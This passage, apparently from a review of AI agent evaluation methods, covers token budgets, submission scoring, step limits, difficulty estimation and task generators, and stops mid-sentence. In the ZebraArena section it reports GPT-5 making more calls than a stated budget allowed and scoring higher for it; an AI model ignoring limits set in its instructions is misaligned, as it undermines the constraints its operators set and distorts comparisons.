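McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used truncation to plot score curves over very large budgets. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They compared six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three generations each of Claude Opus and GPT-5, on five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) and HealthBench (medical conversations).

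Every model attempted each of the 398 tasks five times in each of the two conditions, for a total of 23,880 episodes across all models. All episodes used the same basic harness. The agents had a command line and Python on the first three benchmarks, but on the last two they had only a tool for submitting answers.

The token limits ranged from 5 million to 30 million per episode, depending on the benchmark. When the history passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. An agent could submit up to 999 answers. To prevent endless loops, a judge model ended an episode if three or more submissions in a row were equivalent.

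In the condition without feedback, the agent received only the message "Your answer has been saved" after submitting and could continue. In the "oracle" feedback condition, the harness reported whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, the answer's score) and ended the episode after a fully correct answer.

For each episode *i*, let *sᵢ* be the best score it reached and κᵢ the number of tokens used when it first reached that score. Then

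Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

and the curve S(t) is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all episodes. Take an invented set of 200 pass-or-fail episodes with a cap of 10 million tokens. If 90 have succeeded by 1 million tokens, 117 by 5 million and 120 by 10 million, then S(t) is 45%, 58.5% and 60% at those points.

To test whether a curve is still rising when it ends, McFadyen and colleagues calculate its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

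g_cap = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

In the invented example, the slope is (60 − 58.5) / 0.301, or about 5 points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat a slope below 1 as a plateau.

A few episodes can move a model across that threshold. A slope of 1 corresponds to a gain of 0.3 points over the last doubling, which is one or two extra successes in the 500 episodes that a model ran on a 100-task benchmark in one condition. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks and thus 60 such episodes, so one extra success in that doubling gives a slope of 5.5. A pattern shared by all the models is better evidence, as on TerminalBench, where all six were still improving at 10 million tokens.

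The table compares the tested caps with the upper end of the budgets evaluators usually allow. The last column divides each gain by the base-ten logarithm of the increase in budget to make the benchmarks easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested cap (tokens) | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 points | about 6 |
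| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 points | about 12 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 points | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 points | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 points | about 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain looks small mainly because the tested cap was only 1.4 times the usual budget. That budget is already high because it is based on the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, converted into tokens, while the median task allows 15 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

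The gains also varied widely between models, with a spread of about 10 points around the average on Humanity's Last Exam and 11 on FrontierMath. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it.

### Which submission counts

S(t) gives credit for any correct submission, even if the agent later replaces it with a wrong one. This flatters the curve when the agent has no feedback, because neither the agent nor a user would know which answer to trust. The size of the effect is easy to see in a simple case. If each of *k* independent guesses has a chance *q* of being right, then the chance that at least one is right is

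1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With a 10% chance per guess, twelve guesses give a 72% chance of a "success". Real submissions are less independent than this, and McFadyen and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam to limit guessing. Still, going from the first submission to the best one raised every score:

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | +9.3 points | +25.2 points |
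| SWE-Bench Pro | +12.7 points | +16.0 points |
| HealthBench | +12.7 points | +15.7 points |
| TerminalBench | +8.4 points | +12.4 points |
| FrontierMath | +5.3 points | +7.5 points |

HealthBench is scored here with a pass mark instead of its usual continuous score. Resubmitting raised its results by about 14 points, compared with 0.3 from a larger token budget. This suggests that allowing only one submission could affect HealthBench results far more than limiting tokens.

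First-submission scoring measures the agent's initial judgement and gives no credit for later corrections. Last-submission scoring is closer to ordinary use, where the agent decides when it has finished. In the runs without feedback, scoring the first or last submission instead of the best lowered the results on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. The paper says that neither rule changed the SWE-Bench Pro result. That is plausible for the last submission, since models tended to keep a correct repair once they had one, but it can't be true for the first if the best submission added 12.7 points.

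Feedback on correctness is realistic for a programmer who can run a full set of tests, but less realistic for an open research question, where nobody has the answer yet. The condition with feedback therefore measures what an agent can do with a reliable checker, which may be worth measuring but is different from what the agent can do without one.

### One long attempt or several short ones

An agent can spend a budget serially, in one long episode, or in parallel, across several independent ones. Suppose that a single episode with budget B solves a particular task with probability *p*(B). Splitting the budget among *k* episodes gives at least one success with probability

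1 − (1 − p(B/k))ᵏ

Suppose one run of 10 million tokens succeeds 60% of the time. If a run of 1 million tokens succeeds 20% of the time, ten short runs have an 89% chance of at least one success. If the short run succeeds only 5% of the time, that chance falls to 40%, and the single long run is better.

McFadyen and colleagues made this comparison at each benchmark's token cap. Ten short episodes raised the average result from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench, two benchmarks where a model needs few tokens to answer. On the other three benchmarks, which require a long series of actions, the gains were 3 to 6 points. Newer models tended to gain less. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse on FrontierMath when ten episodes shared the budget.

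These results again count a task as solved if any episode solves it, but in practice someone has to choose among the ten answers. For their main parallel comparison, Liu and colleagues instead used a majority vote, which needs no answer key but fails whenever the correct answer is in the minority.

### Step limits and plateaus

Studies that vary the number of steps or tool calls seem to give conflicting results on whether a larger budget helps. In the results below, the harness enforced a limit without informing the agent. One row comes from *DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026), which tests data analysis on a simulated desktop and counts each mouse or keyboard action as a step. The other three rows come from Liu and colleagues and count tool calls.

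| Benchmark | Model | Limits | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSAgentBench | GPT-4o | 15, 30, 50 | 24.5%, 25.5%, 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemini-3-Flash | 50, 60, 70 | 36.8%, 53.2%, 63.0% |
| BrowseComp | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 30, 50, 100 per tool | 10.5%, 12.4%, 12.6% |
| τ²-bench Retail | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 10, 30, 50 | 47.8%, 59.0%, 59.0% |

Allowing 20 more calls added 26 points on SWE-bench Verified, while allowing 35 more steps added 1.3 points on DSAgentBench. The second gain is hard to distinguish from chance, since rerunning the same 15-step evaluation lowered the score by 0.9 points, from 24.5% to 23.6%.

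Dong and colleagues also found a plateau when they tested limits of 5, 10 and 15 tool calls per question on EpiBench, where an episode usually has four to six questions. Success rose between 5 and 10 calls and then hardly changed. EpiBench uses live web search, so changes to websites could have added some variation to the results.

A score saturates when a larger budget no longer raises it. One possible reason is that the agent stops on its own before reaching the limit. If the agent isn't told its limit, raising the limit can change only the episodes that reached the old one, apart from chance. On BrowseComp, Gemini-2.5-Pro reached a limit of 50 searches on 0.8% of questions, so doubling the limit could add at most 0.8 points. The model averaged 14 searches even when it could make 100. Liu and colleagues report that it stopped because it concluded that it had an answer or was stuck.

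Other agents reach the limit but don't benefit from extra steps. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues inspected for errors, GPT-4o used all its steps 94% of the time, and four-fifths of its failures came from misreading or misusing what was on the screen. Allowing 35 more steps doesn't help an agent that keeps clicking the wrong button. They conclude that the step limit isn't the main obstacle on DSAgentBench, but they varied it only for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 56.7% of the tasks with 15 steps and might benefit more from a higher limit.

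A plateau can also come from a limit other than the interaction budget. DSAgentBench's standard settings cap each response at 2,000 tokens and each task at 30 minutes, and either cap could stop an agent that still has steps left. EpiBench turns the tools off for the last question, and an episode succeeds only if every answer is right, so additional calls on the earlier questions can't fix a final answer that needs another look at a paper. When Dong and colleagues allowed tools on the last question, success rose substantially.

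The AISI curves have a similar complication. Without feedback, the rule against repeated answers ended every HealthBench episode and 98% of Humanity's Last Exam episodes before they reached the token cap. So the flat HealthBench curve doesn't show what a model would do with 10 million tokens, because no model used that many without feedback. But on TerminalBench, 34% of episodes without feedback ran out of tokens.

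To find the cause of a plateau, the evaluator should record why each episode stopped and then relax the other limits. Relaxing them one at a time may not be enough, because an agent that is short of both steps and minutes will gain little if only one limit is raised.

The effect of extra computation also depends on whether the model can use tools. When Cui and colleagues put a compressed version of the evidence in the prompt, raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to high lowered its score from 43.2 to 26.2. When the model could look up files and run calculations, the same change raised its score from 51.3 to 73.8. They suggest that longer reasoning over fixed evidence reinforces early mistakes, while tools give the model a chance to correct them. EarthVerse scores failed runs as zero, so unfinished responses might account for some of the drop without tools.

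### Agents that manage their own budget

Liu and colleagues extended the Budget Tracker into a full harness called BATS (Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling). It first divides the clues in a question into those that can suggest candidate answers and those that can only confirm one. The agent keeps a branching checklist of what it has tried and adjusts its plan to the number of calls left. When it proposes an answer, a separate check marks each condition in the question as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify.

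The agent accepts the answer, keeps investigating or switches to another line of search, depending on the result and the remaining budget. If it keeps investigating or switches, a summary replaces the old history. The process ends when the agent has no calls left for one of its tools, and a model then chooses among the accepted answers.

To compare agents that use different mixtures of reasoning and searching, Liu and colleagues convert both into money:

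C = c_token + Σᵢ cᵢPᵢ

Here c_token is the total price of the tokens, with a discount for text the provider has cached, *cᵢ* is the number of calls to tool *i*, and *Pᵢ* is the price of one call. Each search or page visit costs a tenth of a cent. With a limit of 100 calls per tool, the ordinary ReAct agent averaged 15.6 calls per BrowseComp question, which cost about 1.6 cents out of a total of 9.9. Tokens made up most of the cost, even though the limit applied only to calls.

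Measuring what the agents actually use changes the main comparison. With Gemini-2.5-Pro and the same limit of 100 calls per tool, BATS scored 24.6% on BrowseComp and ReAct scored 12.6%. But BATS used much more of its budget, making about 101 calls per question, and cost $1.10 per question, roughly eleven times as much as ReAct.

In the ablations, adding the tracker to ReAct raised the score from 12.6% to 14.6%. A version of BATS that added planning and checking but stopped at its first accepted answer scored 18.7%. Letting BATS use its remaining calls for new attempts added another 5.9 points, about half of the total gain.

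Liu and colleagues also compared BATS with repeated ReAct runs and a majority vote, at matched cost. On the Chinese version of BrowseComp, BATS scored above 37% at about 23 cents per question, while the repeated runs needed more than 50 cents for a similar score. BATS therefore seems to use money more efficiently, and this comparison is much better evidence for that than the one with equal call limits.

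### A fixed budget or a score curve

AISI argues that a single fixed budget increasingly understates what new models can do. In its cybersecurity tasks and in software tasks from METR, an evaluation organization, the minimum number of tokens any agent needed to solve a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. In one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

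The choice of budget also affects estimates of progress. AISI measures a model's "80% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with an 80% success rate. For one recent model, the horizon on cybersecurity tasks was about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. Across models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

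The evidence that newer models gain more from extra tokens is less general than AISI's summary suggests. McFadyen and colleagues measured how quickly each model's score rose with the budget after it began to solve tasks, then compared this with the model's release date using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if they are opposite and near 0 if they are unrelated. τ was 0.94 on AISI's cybersecurity tasks and 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but only 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro, 0.07 on Humanity's Last Exam and −0.07 on HealthBench. On the last three benchmarks, a fixed budget may not become more misleading as models improve.

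Some budgets are still worth keeping fixed, because comparing models requires matched budgets and results at a small budget are useful to anyone who can't afford a large one. Large budgets are also expensive to test. Evaluating one frontier model on EarthVerse cost over $2,500, even though leading models averaged roughly 160,000 to 225,000 tokens per task, far below AISI's caps.

McFadyen and colleagues propose keeping the conditions fixed and reporting the full curve of score against budget, over the same wide range of budgets for every model. Suppose model 1 scores 40% with 1 million tokens and 50% with 10 million, while model 2 scores 30% and 60%. If both scores rise steadily with the logarithm of the budget, the curves cross at about 3 million tokens. A test at only one of the two budgets would put one model 10 points ahead without showing that the ranking depends on the budget.

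This answers most of the objection and keeps the results comparable. Truncating the runs at the highest budget produces the whole curve without further runs, but it doesn't show what agents would do if they knew about a smaller limit. If agents will know their limits in use, the evaluator needs separate runs with announced limits at a few points along the curve.

Evaluators still have to choose a unit for the horizontal axis. On EarthVerse, GPT-5.6 Terra used 183,000 tokens per task and GPT-5.6 Sol used 206,000, so they would be close together on a token axis. Yet Terra reached 98% of Sol's score at less than half the cost. If evaluators record tokens, tool calls, time, submissions and cost for every episode, readers can redraw the curve in the unit that matters to them.

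Current reports often omit limits on interaction. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 papers, model documents and leaderboard pages for the benchmarks they studied. They found no token limit in 69% of them, no time limit in 77% and no turn limit in 93%, and 46% didn't state how many submissions the agent could make. Even with full records, a curve that is still rising at its highest budget gives only a lower bound on what the model could score. AISI lists predicting the rest of the curve from runs with smaller budgets as an open problem.

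## Controlling how hard the tasks are

Tools, format and budget all act on some task set, Q, which is the last condition in the score function. Benchmarks often label their tasks easy, medium or hard, as if difficulty belonged to the task alone. But an agent's chance of success depends on the other four conditions too, so a more exact definition is

difficulty of q = 1 − P(success on q | M, A, F, B)

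where *q* is one task. With a calculator, multiplying an eleven-digit number by a twelve-digit one takes a single call, while a model working in text will usually get a digit wrong. A task that takes at least 12 calls has a difficulty of 1 under a 10-call limit, even for a perfect agent. An evaluator who wants to vary difficulty therefore has to keep the tools and limits the same, and one who wants to vary the tools has to know which tasks need them.

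### Tasks that need a tool and tasks that don't

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, present a benchmark called When2Tool for studying this need directly. It has 18 small environments that run locally and always return the same replies. They cover three reasons to need a tool, each at three levels:

| Reason | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calculation is too large | 20 + 20 | (810 × 87) − 85 + 178 | A product of eleven- and twelve-digit numbers |
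| The model may not know the fact | The capital of France | The chemical symbol for tin | A detail about an invented organization |
| The procedure has too many steps | The length of the word "hello" | The sum of the first five squares | The output of a loop that runs 111 times |

To check the difficulty levels, Sun and colleagues ran six models on every task without tools. On average, the models solved 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones. The labels match these averages better than they match each model's results. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, solved 37.0% of the easy tasks, while Qwen3-32B solved 69.1% of the medium ones.

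Sun and colleagues then gave the models tools and tried to discourage unnecessary calls. One prompt told the model that tools were expensive and that it should use them sparingly. To compare the levels, they divide the change in accuracy by the number of calls saved per task:

cost per saved call = ΔAcc / (−ΔTC)

These are the averages for the six models on the 15 environments that don't require a chain of calls, compared with a neutral prompt:

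| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in calls per task | −0.55 | −0.47 | −0.35 |
| Change in accuracy (points) | −6.3 | −7.9 | −11.1 |
| Accuracy cost per saved call | −11.3 | −16.9 | −31.5 |

The prompt suppressed useful calls along with wasteful ones, and each call it removed lowered accuracy almost three times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones. Some of that difference would appear even if the prompt removed calls at random, because models can rarely solve the hard tasks without a tool. The prompt was slightly selective, since it removed fewer calls on hard tasks. The two Llama models were exceptions, making fewer calls with this prompt but scoring one or two points higher.

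Sun and colleagues found a better way to choose which calls to skip. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations, before it wrote anything, whether it would fail without a tool. They then began the model's reply with a sentence stating whether it needed one. This saved 0.48 calls per task and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, while the prompt saved 0.46 calls and lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. However, the classifier had the advantage of training on 900 labelled tasks from the same environments.

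Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool had mixed results. It reduced the harm from skipping calls on easy tasks for some Qwen models, but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. That model wrote that it would call a tool but then produced no valid call.

### Setting difficulty with a generator

Three difficulty levels are enough to separate tasks that need a tool from tasks that don't, but too few to find the point where an agent starts to fail. A task generator with numerical settings can increase one demand of a task in small steps.

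*AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) generates partly completed schedules with five rows and seven columns, and the agent has to fill in the hidden slots. The number of hidden slots, H, ranges from 1 to 21 and determines how long the task is. The decoy budget, B, ranges from 0 to 25 and determines how many misleading candidates the schedule contains.

In one generated task, the schedule is a week of courses. One slot needs a course with a difficulty rating of at most 4 and a price of at most 460, and the agent has 25 candidates. Seventeen break one of these two rules, so the agent can eliminate them by looking at that slot alone. Seven are decoys that satisfy both rules but make the whole week impossible, for example by pushing the total price above 10,895. Only the remaining course, C443, fits. The agent can ask which candidates meet a condition and check whether the schedule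 obeys the rules, but the check returns only yes or no. Every reply comes from a stored file.

Both settings worked as intended. With no decoys, the number of steps rose roughly in line with H. With H fixed at 15, scores fell as B rose. Across 324 tasks, the average scores of 13 models ranged from 0.6% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 84.9% for the largest. The benchmark has only six tasks for each combination of H and B, so one extra failure lowers its score by about 17 points. The overall trends are much more reliable than the score for any single combination.

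*ZebraArena* (Zhao, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) varies how much information the agent has to obtain. It starts from zebra puzzles, in which a list of clues determines who lives in which house, with which pet, drink and so on. A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)ᴹ possible arrangements before any clues, or 216 for three houses and three attributes. ZebraArena withholds between one and six clues, so several arrangements fit the remaining clues. The agent can ask yes-or-no questions about the solution, such as whether a certain person lives in the second house. It can ask fewer questions if it deduces more from each answer.

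Withholding more clues made the puzzles harder for some models and easier for others. These are the accuracies on large puzzles:

| Clues withheld | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.4% | 90.8% | 81.6% | 70.4% |
| 3 | 98.7% | 97.4% | 43.8% | 55.6% |
| 6 | 100.0% | 99.2% | 21.5% | 65.3% |

With one clue missing, GPT-5 sometimes answered without asking anything and was usually wrong when it did. With six missing, it always asked at least six questions and averaged 26.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3 and asked fewer than six on 37% of the puzzles. The number of withheld clues therefore measures how much information is missing, which isn't the same as how hard the puzzle is for a given agent. (The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of about 60% on hard puzzles for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the detailed results for GPT-5 don't support that.)

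A small budget could also make the puzzles much harder for some models. On medium puzzles with four withheld clues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.9% with no stated limit, 12.1% when the prompt gave it a budget of four calls, and 67.6% with a budget of 12. The harness displayed the budget but didn't enforce it. With a budget of four, Gemini mostly kept to the limit, while GPT-5 made 7.5 calls on average and scored 97.7%. Comparing their scores at that budget would therefore favor GPT-5 for ignoring the instruction.

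Part of Gemini's drop reflects a budget that was too small. Zhao and colleagues say four calls are enough for an optimal agent here because four clues are missing, but the agent doesn't know which four. Four yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2⁴ = 16 arrangements, and their figures for the information gained per question imply that well over 16 were typically possible at the start. Even a perfect reasoner would then need some luck to finish in four calls.

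### What else changes with a setting

A generator's settings aren't always independent. In AgentCE-Bench, a task with one hidden slot and 25 candidates has room for at most 24 decoys, so the top decoy setting of 25 can't apply as described. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (Anand, Wang and Du, 2026) studies this problem in a family of tasks that require exactly eight operations.

For each operation, the agent chooses one of several candidates, and the right choice depends on a number stored in a register. For example, with four candidates and a register that holds 6, the right candidate is the one with code 2, because 6 divided by 4 leaves a remainder of 2. A correct choice changes one register by a known amount, and a wrong choice ends the episode. Anand and colleagues vary the length of the longest chain of dependent operations, the number of candidates, the number of registers, and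 whether each reply repeats the current register values. They also arrange the dependencies either as separate chains or as layers in which every operation must wait for the whole previous layer. With 256 random seeds for each combination of settings, there are 49,152 tasks.

Lengthening the longest chain seems to change only the depth of the task, since the amount of work stays the same. An exact count shows that it changes much more:

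| Longest chain | Arrangement | Valid orders of the eight operations | Reachable sets of completed operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Either | 40,320 | 256 |
| 2 | Chains | 2,520 | 81 |
| 2 | Layers | 576 | 31 |
| 8 | Either | 1 | 9 |

A deeper task leaves the agent fewer valid orders and fewer situations to deal with, and no choice of seeds can separate these effects. Tasks of the same depth can also differ in the chance of success for an agent that picks its order at random. At a depth of 2, that chance is 1 in 16 (2,520/40,320) with chains and 1 in 70 with layers.

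Anand and colleagues tested the tasks on short programs with known weaknesses. A program that checked one candidate and then guessed solved every task with two candidates and none with eight. The number of candidates made no difference to a program that indexed them in advance. A program that remembered only two registers solved every task when the replies repeated the register values, but about 1% of the eight-register tasks when they didn't. Whether adding candidates or registers makes a task harder therefore depends on how the agent works and what it can see.

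Sometimes a task withholds information that no agent can recover by reasoning. In one variant, the registers took new random values after every operation. A program with a perfect memory still solved every task if it was shown the new values. If it was shown only the initial ones, it had to guess seven times from four candidates, so its chance of success was (1/4)⁷, or 1 in 16,384.

Allowing more mistakes can make tasks easier. When Anand and colleagues allowed up to 56 wrong choices, a program that simply ruled out failed candidates solved every task. It averaged about 28 calls, while an agent that knew the answers would need eight.

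These experiments show that the tasks can detect known weaknesses in simple programs. The evidence from language models is much weaker. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters completed none of 256 tasks, so its results can't show which settings matter. GPT-6 Luna completed eight of 16 tasks, but all 16 came from only two random seeds. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether any of the results apply to real work.

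### Estimating difficulty from results

Most real tasks have no setting to adjust, but their difficulty can be inferred from who solves them. Item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for examinations, gives each agent *a* an ability θₐ and each task *t* a difficulty βₜ. In its simplest form,

P(a solves t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θₐ − βₜ))

An agent whose ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (β) has a 50% chance of completing it. A fitting procedure finds the values of θ and β that best explain all the recorded successes and failures. Unlike plain success rates, the resulting difficulty estimates account for some tasks having been attempted mainly by strong agents.

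Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, fitted this model to results from 17 agent benchmarks. Their main analysis covers 5,230 tasks and 497 agent configurations. One task from SWE-bench Verified, which asks for a change to the web framework Django, has a β of 2.58. The average ability is set to zero, so an average agent's chance of solving the task is

1 / (1 + e^2.58) ≈ 0.070

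or 7.0%. The observed success rate was 9.0%. The two figures needn't match exactly, because the observed rate combines strong and weak agents.

The model gives each task a single difficulty, β, for all agents. If agent 1 has a calculator and agent 2 doesn't, a long multiplication may be easier than a logic puzzle for agent 1 and harder for agent 2, but a single β per task can't represent both orderings. An evaluator who plans to add or remove tools should therefore estimate difficulty separately for each set of tools. The estimate also reflects anything else that makes agents fail, including unclear instructions and faulty tests.

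Estimating β this way is expensive because many agents must attempt each task. Krsteski and Meyer tried to predict it from the task's description instead. Their predictors included the length and structure of the text and the uncertainty in several small language models' next-word predictions on a written analysis of the task. For new tasks from benchmarks already in the data, the predicted and fitted difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.399. For a benchmark outside the data, the correlation was 0.225, compared with 0.101 from text length alone. In a related test on unseen benchmarks, a linear predictor identified the harder of two tasks about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These predictions might help a builder sort a long list of candidate tasks, but they can't replace a trial run.

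Krsteski and Meyer also found that a common measure, AUC, makes such predictions look better than they are. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failure, and guessing gives an expected AUC of 0.5. A predictor that gave every task the same difficulty, and so used no information about the tasks, reached 0.715 because strong agents account for more of the successes.

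### How the choice of tasks changes a score

The Django task with a β of 2.58 is hard because its description leaves out information needed to solve it, an omission found in an audit by OpenAI. Krsteski and Meyer report that the audit examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed and found serious problems with the tests or descriptions in 59.4% of them.

Removing broken tasks is reasonable, but it changes scores without any change in the agents. If the removed tasks make up a share *w* of the benchmark and an agent scores *s* on them, its overall score goes from S to

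S′ = (S − w·s) / (1 − w)

Here is an invented example with two agents and 82 tasks removed from 500:

| | All 500 tasks | The 82 removed tasks | The remaining 418 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 400 solved (80.0%) | 10 solved | 390 solved (93.3%) |
| Agent 2 | 395 solved (79.0%) | 2 solved | 393 solved (94.0%) |

Both scores rise by more than 13 points, and agent 2 takes the lead. The new ranking may well be better, because an agent that solves a task lacking necessary information may have seen the published fix in training. OpenAI's audit found signs of this for several tasks. But an audit of frequently failed tasks can only find flaws that make agents fail. Tasks whose tests accept wrong solutions remain in the benchmark, so this kind of cleaning tends to raise scores.

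Reporting only part of a benchmark can have a larger effect. According to Yang and colleagues, three models scored about 74–79% on τ²-bench's retail tasks and 34–49% on its telecom tasks. Reporting only the retail score would make any of these models look at least 25 points better than reporting only the telecom score. The telecom tasks also averaged 59.6 steps, more than twice as many as the retail tasks, so a limit of 50 steps would lower the telecom score much more than the retail score.

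The mix of tasks also affects the result of an ablation. When Sun and colleagues told models not to use tools, accuracy fell by 18.1 points on easy tasks, 26.7 on medium ones and 41.4 on hard ones. The overall drop could therefore be anywhere from 18 to 41 points, depending on which tasks the benchmark contains, so evaluators should also report results for each level of difficulty.

Evaluators can prevent most of these problems by deciding before they see the results which tasks to exclude, excluding the same tasks for every agent, and publishing the scores with and without those tasks. If they also publish the outcome of every task, readers can recompute the scores for any subset.

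### Are generated tasks too artificial to rank agents?

A ranking of agents on generated tasks, such as zebra puzzles, may not hold for the real tasks people give them. Yang and colleagues respond that their scores rise with model size. The five standard Qwen3.5 models scored 0.6%, 3.4%, 36.1%, 46.0% and 74.7%, from smallest to largest. This shows that the tasks measure something that improves with scale, but almost any reasonable test would give the same order. The researchers also report the same pattern for three MiniMax models, but those are successive versions of the same size.

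GLM-4.7, with 358 billion parameters, scored 46.9%, about the same as the Qwen model with 9 billion. Perhaps the small model is as good at this kind of planning, or perhaps the format suits it better. The completion cap may also have affected some scores by penalizing models that write a lot, since a run counted as failed if the model exceeded 16,384 tokens in a response more than three times. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without results for the same models on real planning tasks.

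ZebraArena shows a more basic problem, which is that model rankings can change with the puzzle generator's settings. On large puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Qwen3-235B by 11 points with one clue withheld and lost to it by 44 with six withheld. Before using these puzzles to choose between the two models, an evaluator would have to know how much information is missing in the real work and what resources each question takes there.

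A direct test would run the same configurations on generated and real tasks, with the same tools and limits, and compare the two rankings. None of these generators has been tested this way. Another reason for caution is that predictions for unseen benchmarks were weak in Krsteski and Meyer's study, which suggests that what makes tasks hard differs between benchmarks.

The objection is weaker when the evaluator wants to know why an agent fails. A newly generated puzzle can't be in the training data, and the generator records exactly what information was missing. Some findings may also carry over even if rankings don't. Sun and colleagues applied their classifier method to six sets of ordinary search questions and cut search calls by up to 56% without losing accuracy, though they had to train new classifiers on half of each set and tested only one small model. Unnecessary calls therefore appeared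 in both settings, but the evaluator had to measure them again on the real questions.

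## A controlled study of tool menus under fixed limits

A task generator lets an evaluator hold a task fixed while changing the tools, the format or the amount of work around it. *ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations this way, including recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Showing the agents more tools sharply lowered their average score, and most of the loss came from a limit on the length of each response.

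### One task in many versions

In one of the tasks, an agent decides whether to escalate an overdue case. The decision depends on the case's status, a commitment date and a contact, which the agent looks up in simulated business records with a set of six tools. It replies in JSON with its decision and the identifiers of the records that support it. The correct reply is to escalate and cite `source-2`.

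Xu and colleagues call this a task family. The request, the deciding facts, the correct decision and the six tools never change, and a program generates versions that differ in one of four ways:

| What varies | Levels | What changes for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Registered catalogue | 32, 512 or 2,048 tools | A search program picks 16 tools from the catalogue, and the agent sees only those |
| Visible menu | 8, 32 or 128 tools | The prompt defines the six needed tools and a growing number of decoys |
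| Workflow | 2, 4 or 6 reads | The agent has to gather evidence from more records |
| Encoding of results | Raw JSON or one of three alternatives | The same values arrive in a different layout |

The benchmark's 36 families cover accounting, email, files and calendars. Some tasks also require one reversible change to the records, which adds a call.

The decoys closely resemble the needed tools but work on a different workspace, region or collection. The request specifies the right workspace, region and collection, and the system prompt tells the agent to use only tools that match all three. Xu and colleagues ran the decoys 13,158 times, and none returned a record. A longer menu therefore gives the agent more to read without making the right choice ambiguous.

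Going from 8 to 128 tools also lengthens the prompt, because the tool definitions grow from about 3,500 bytes to 55,000. A longer workflow requires more calls, fills the history, and makes later calls depend on earlier ones. The experiment measures the combined effect in each case.

### The limits and the grader

All the main runs used the same limits. Each response could have up to 1,024 completion tokens, and reaching that cap ended the episode. Each episode could use up to 128,000 tokens in total. The agent could make two more calls than the task's proven minimum, and the model could respond at most two more times than that. The harness also stopped an episode early if too few calls remained for the agent to succeed.

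Xu and colleagues defend the completion cap by pointing out that the median response in successful episodes had 152 tokens, and 99% of responses had no more than 476. But any response that needed more than 1,024 tokens had already failed, so these figures exclude it. The figures show that a tool call fits under the cap, but not that there is also room for a model's reasoning. Some providers' completion limits, such as the one in OpenAI's API, cover hidden reasoning tokens as well as visible output.

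The grader checks nine conditions in a fixed order:

1. The needed tools were available.
2. The agent selected them.
3. It completed a valid sequence of calls.
4. Its answer was exactly right.
5. It cited exactly the right records.
6. It made exactly the change the task permits, if any.
7. It changed nothing else.
8. It stayed within the token and call limits.
9. The episode ended properly, without a truncated response.

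An episode succeeds only if all nine conditions hold. The agent can make its calls in any valid order, and no model acts as judge. For each failure, the grader saves a "failure record" of the first unmet condition and how the episode ended, including any limit that stopped it.

### The effect of a longer menu

Xu and colleagues ran every combination of two menu sizes, two workflow lengths and two encodings to measure the effects together. The menu effect is the average difference between runs that differ only in the menu. Separately, they compared the other two encodings with raw JSON.

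| Change | Average effect on success (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Menu from 8 to 128 tools | −12.3 | −14.6 to −9.9 |
| Workflow from short to long | +0.8 | −1.2 to 2.8 |
| Raw to compact results | −3.7 | −5.7 to −1.9 |
| Raw to typed results | −0.7 | −2.4 to 0.9 |
| Raw to linked results | −1.4 | −2.9 to 0.1 |

There were 3,024 matched pairs for the menu. The agent succeeded only with the small menu in 472 of them and only with the large one in 101, so the effect is

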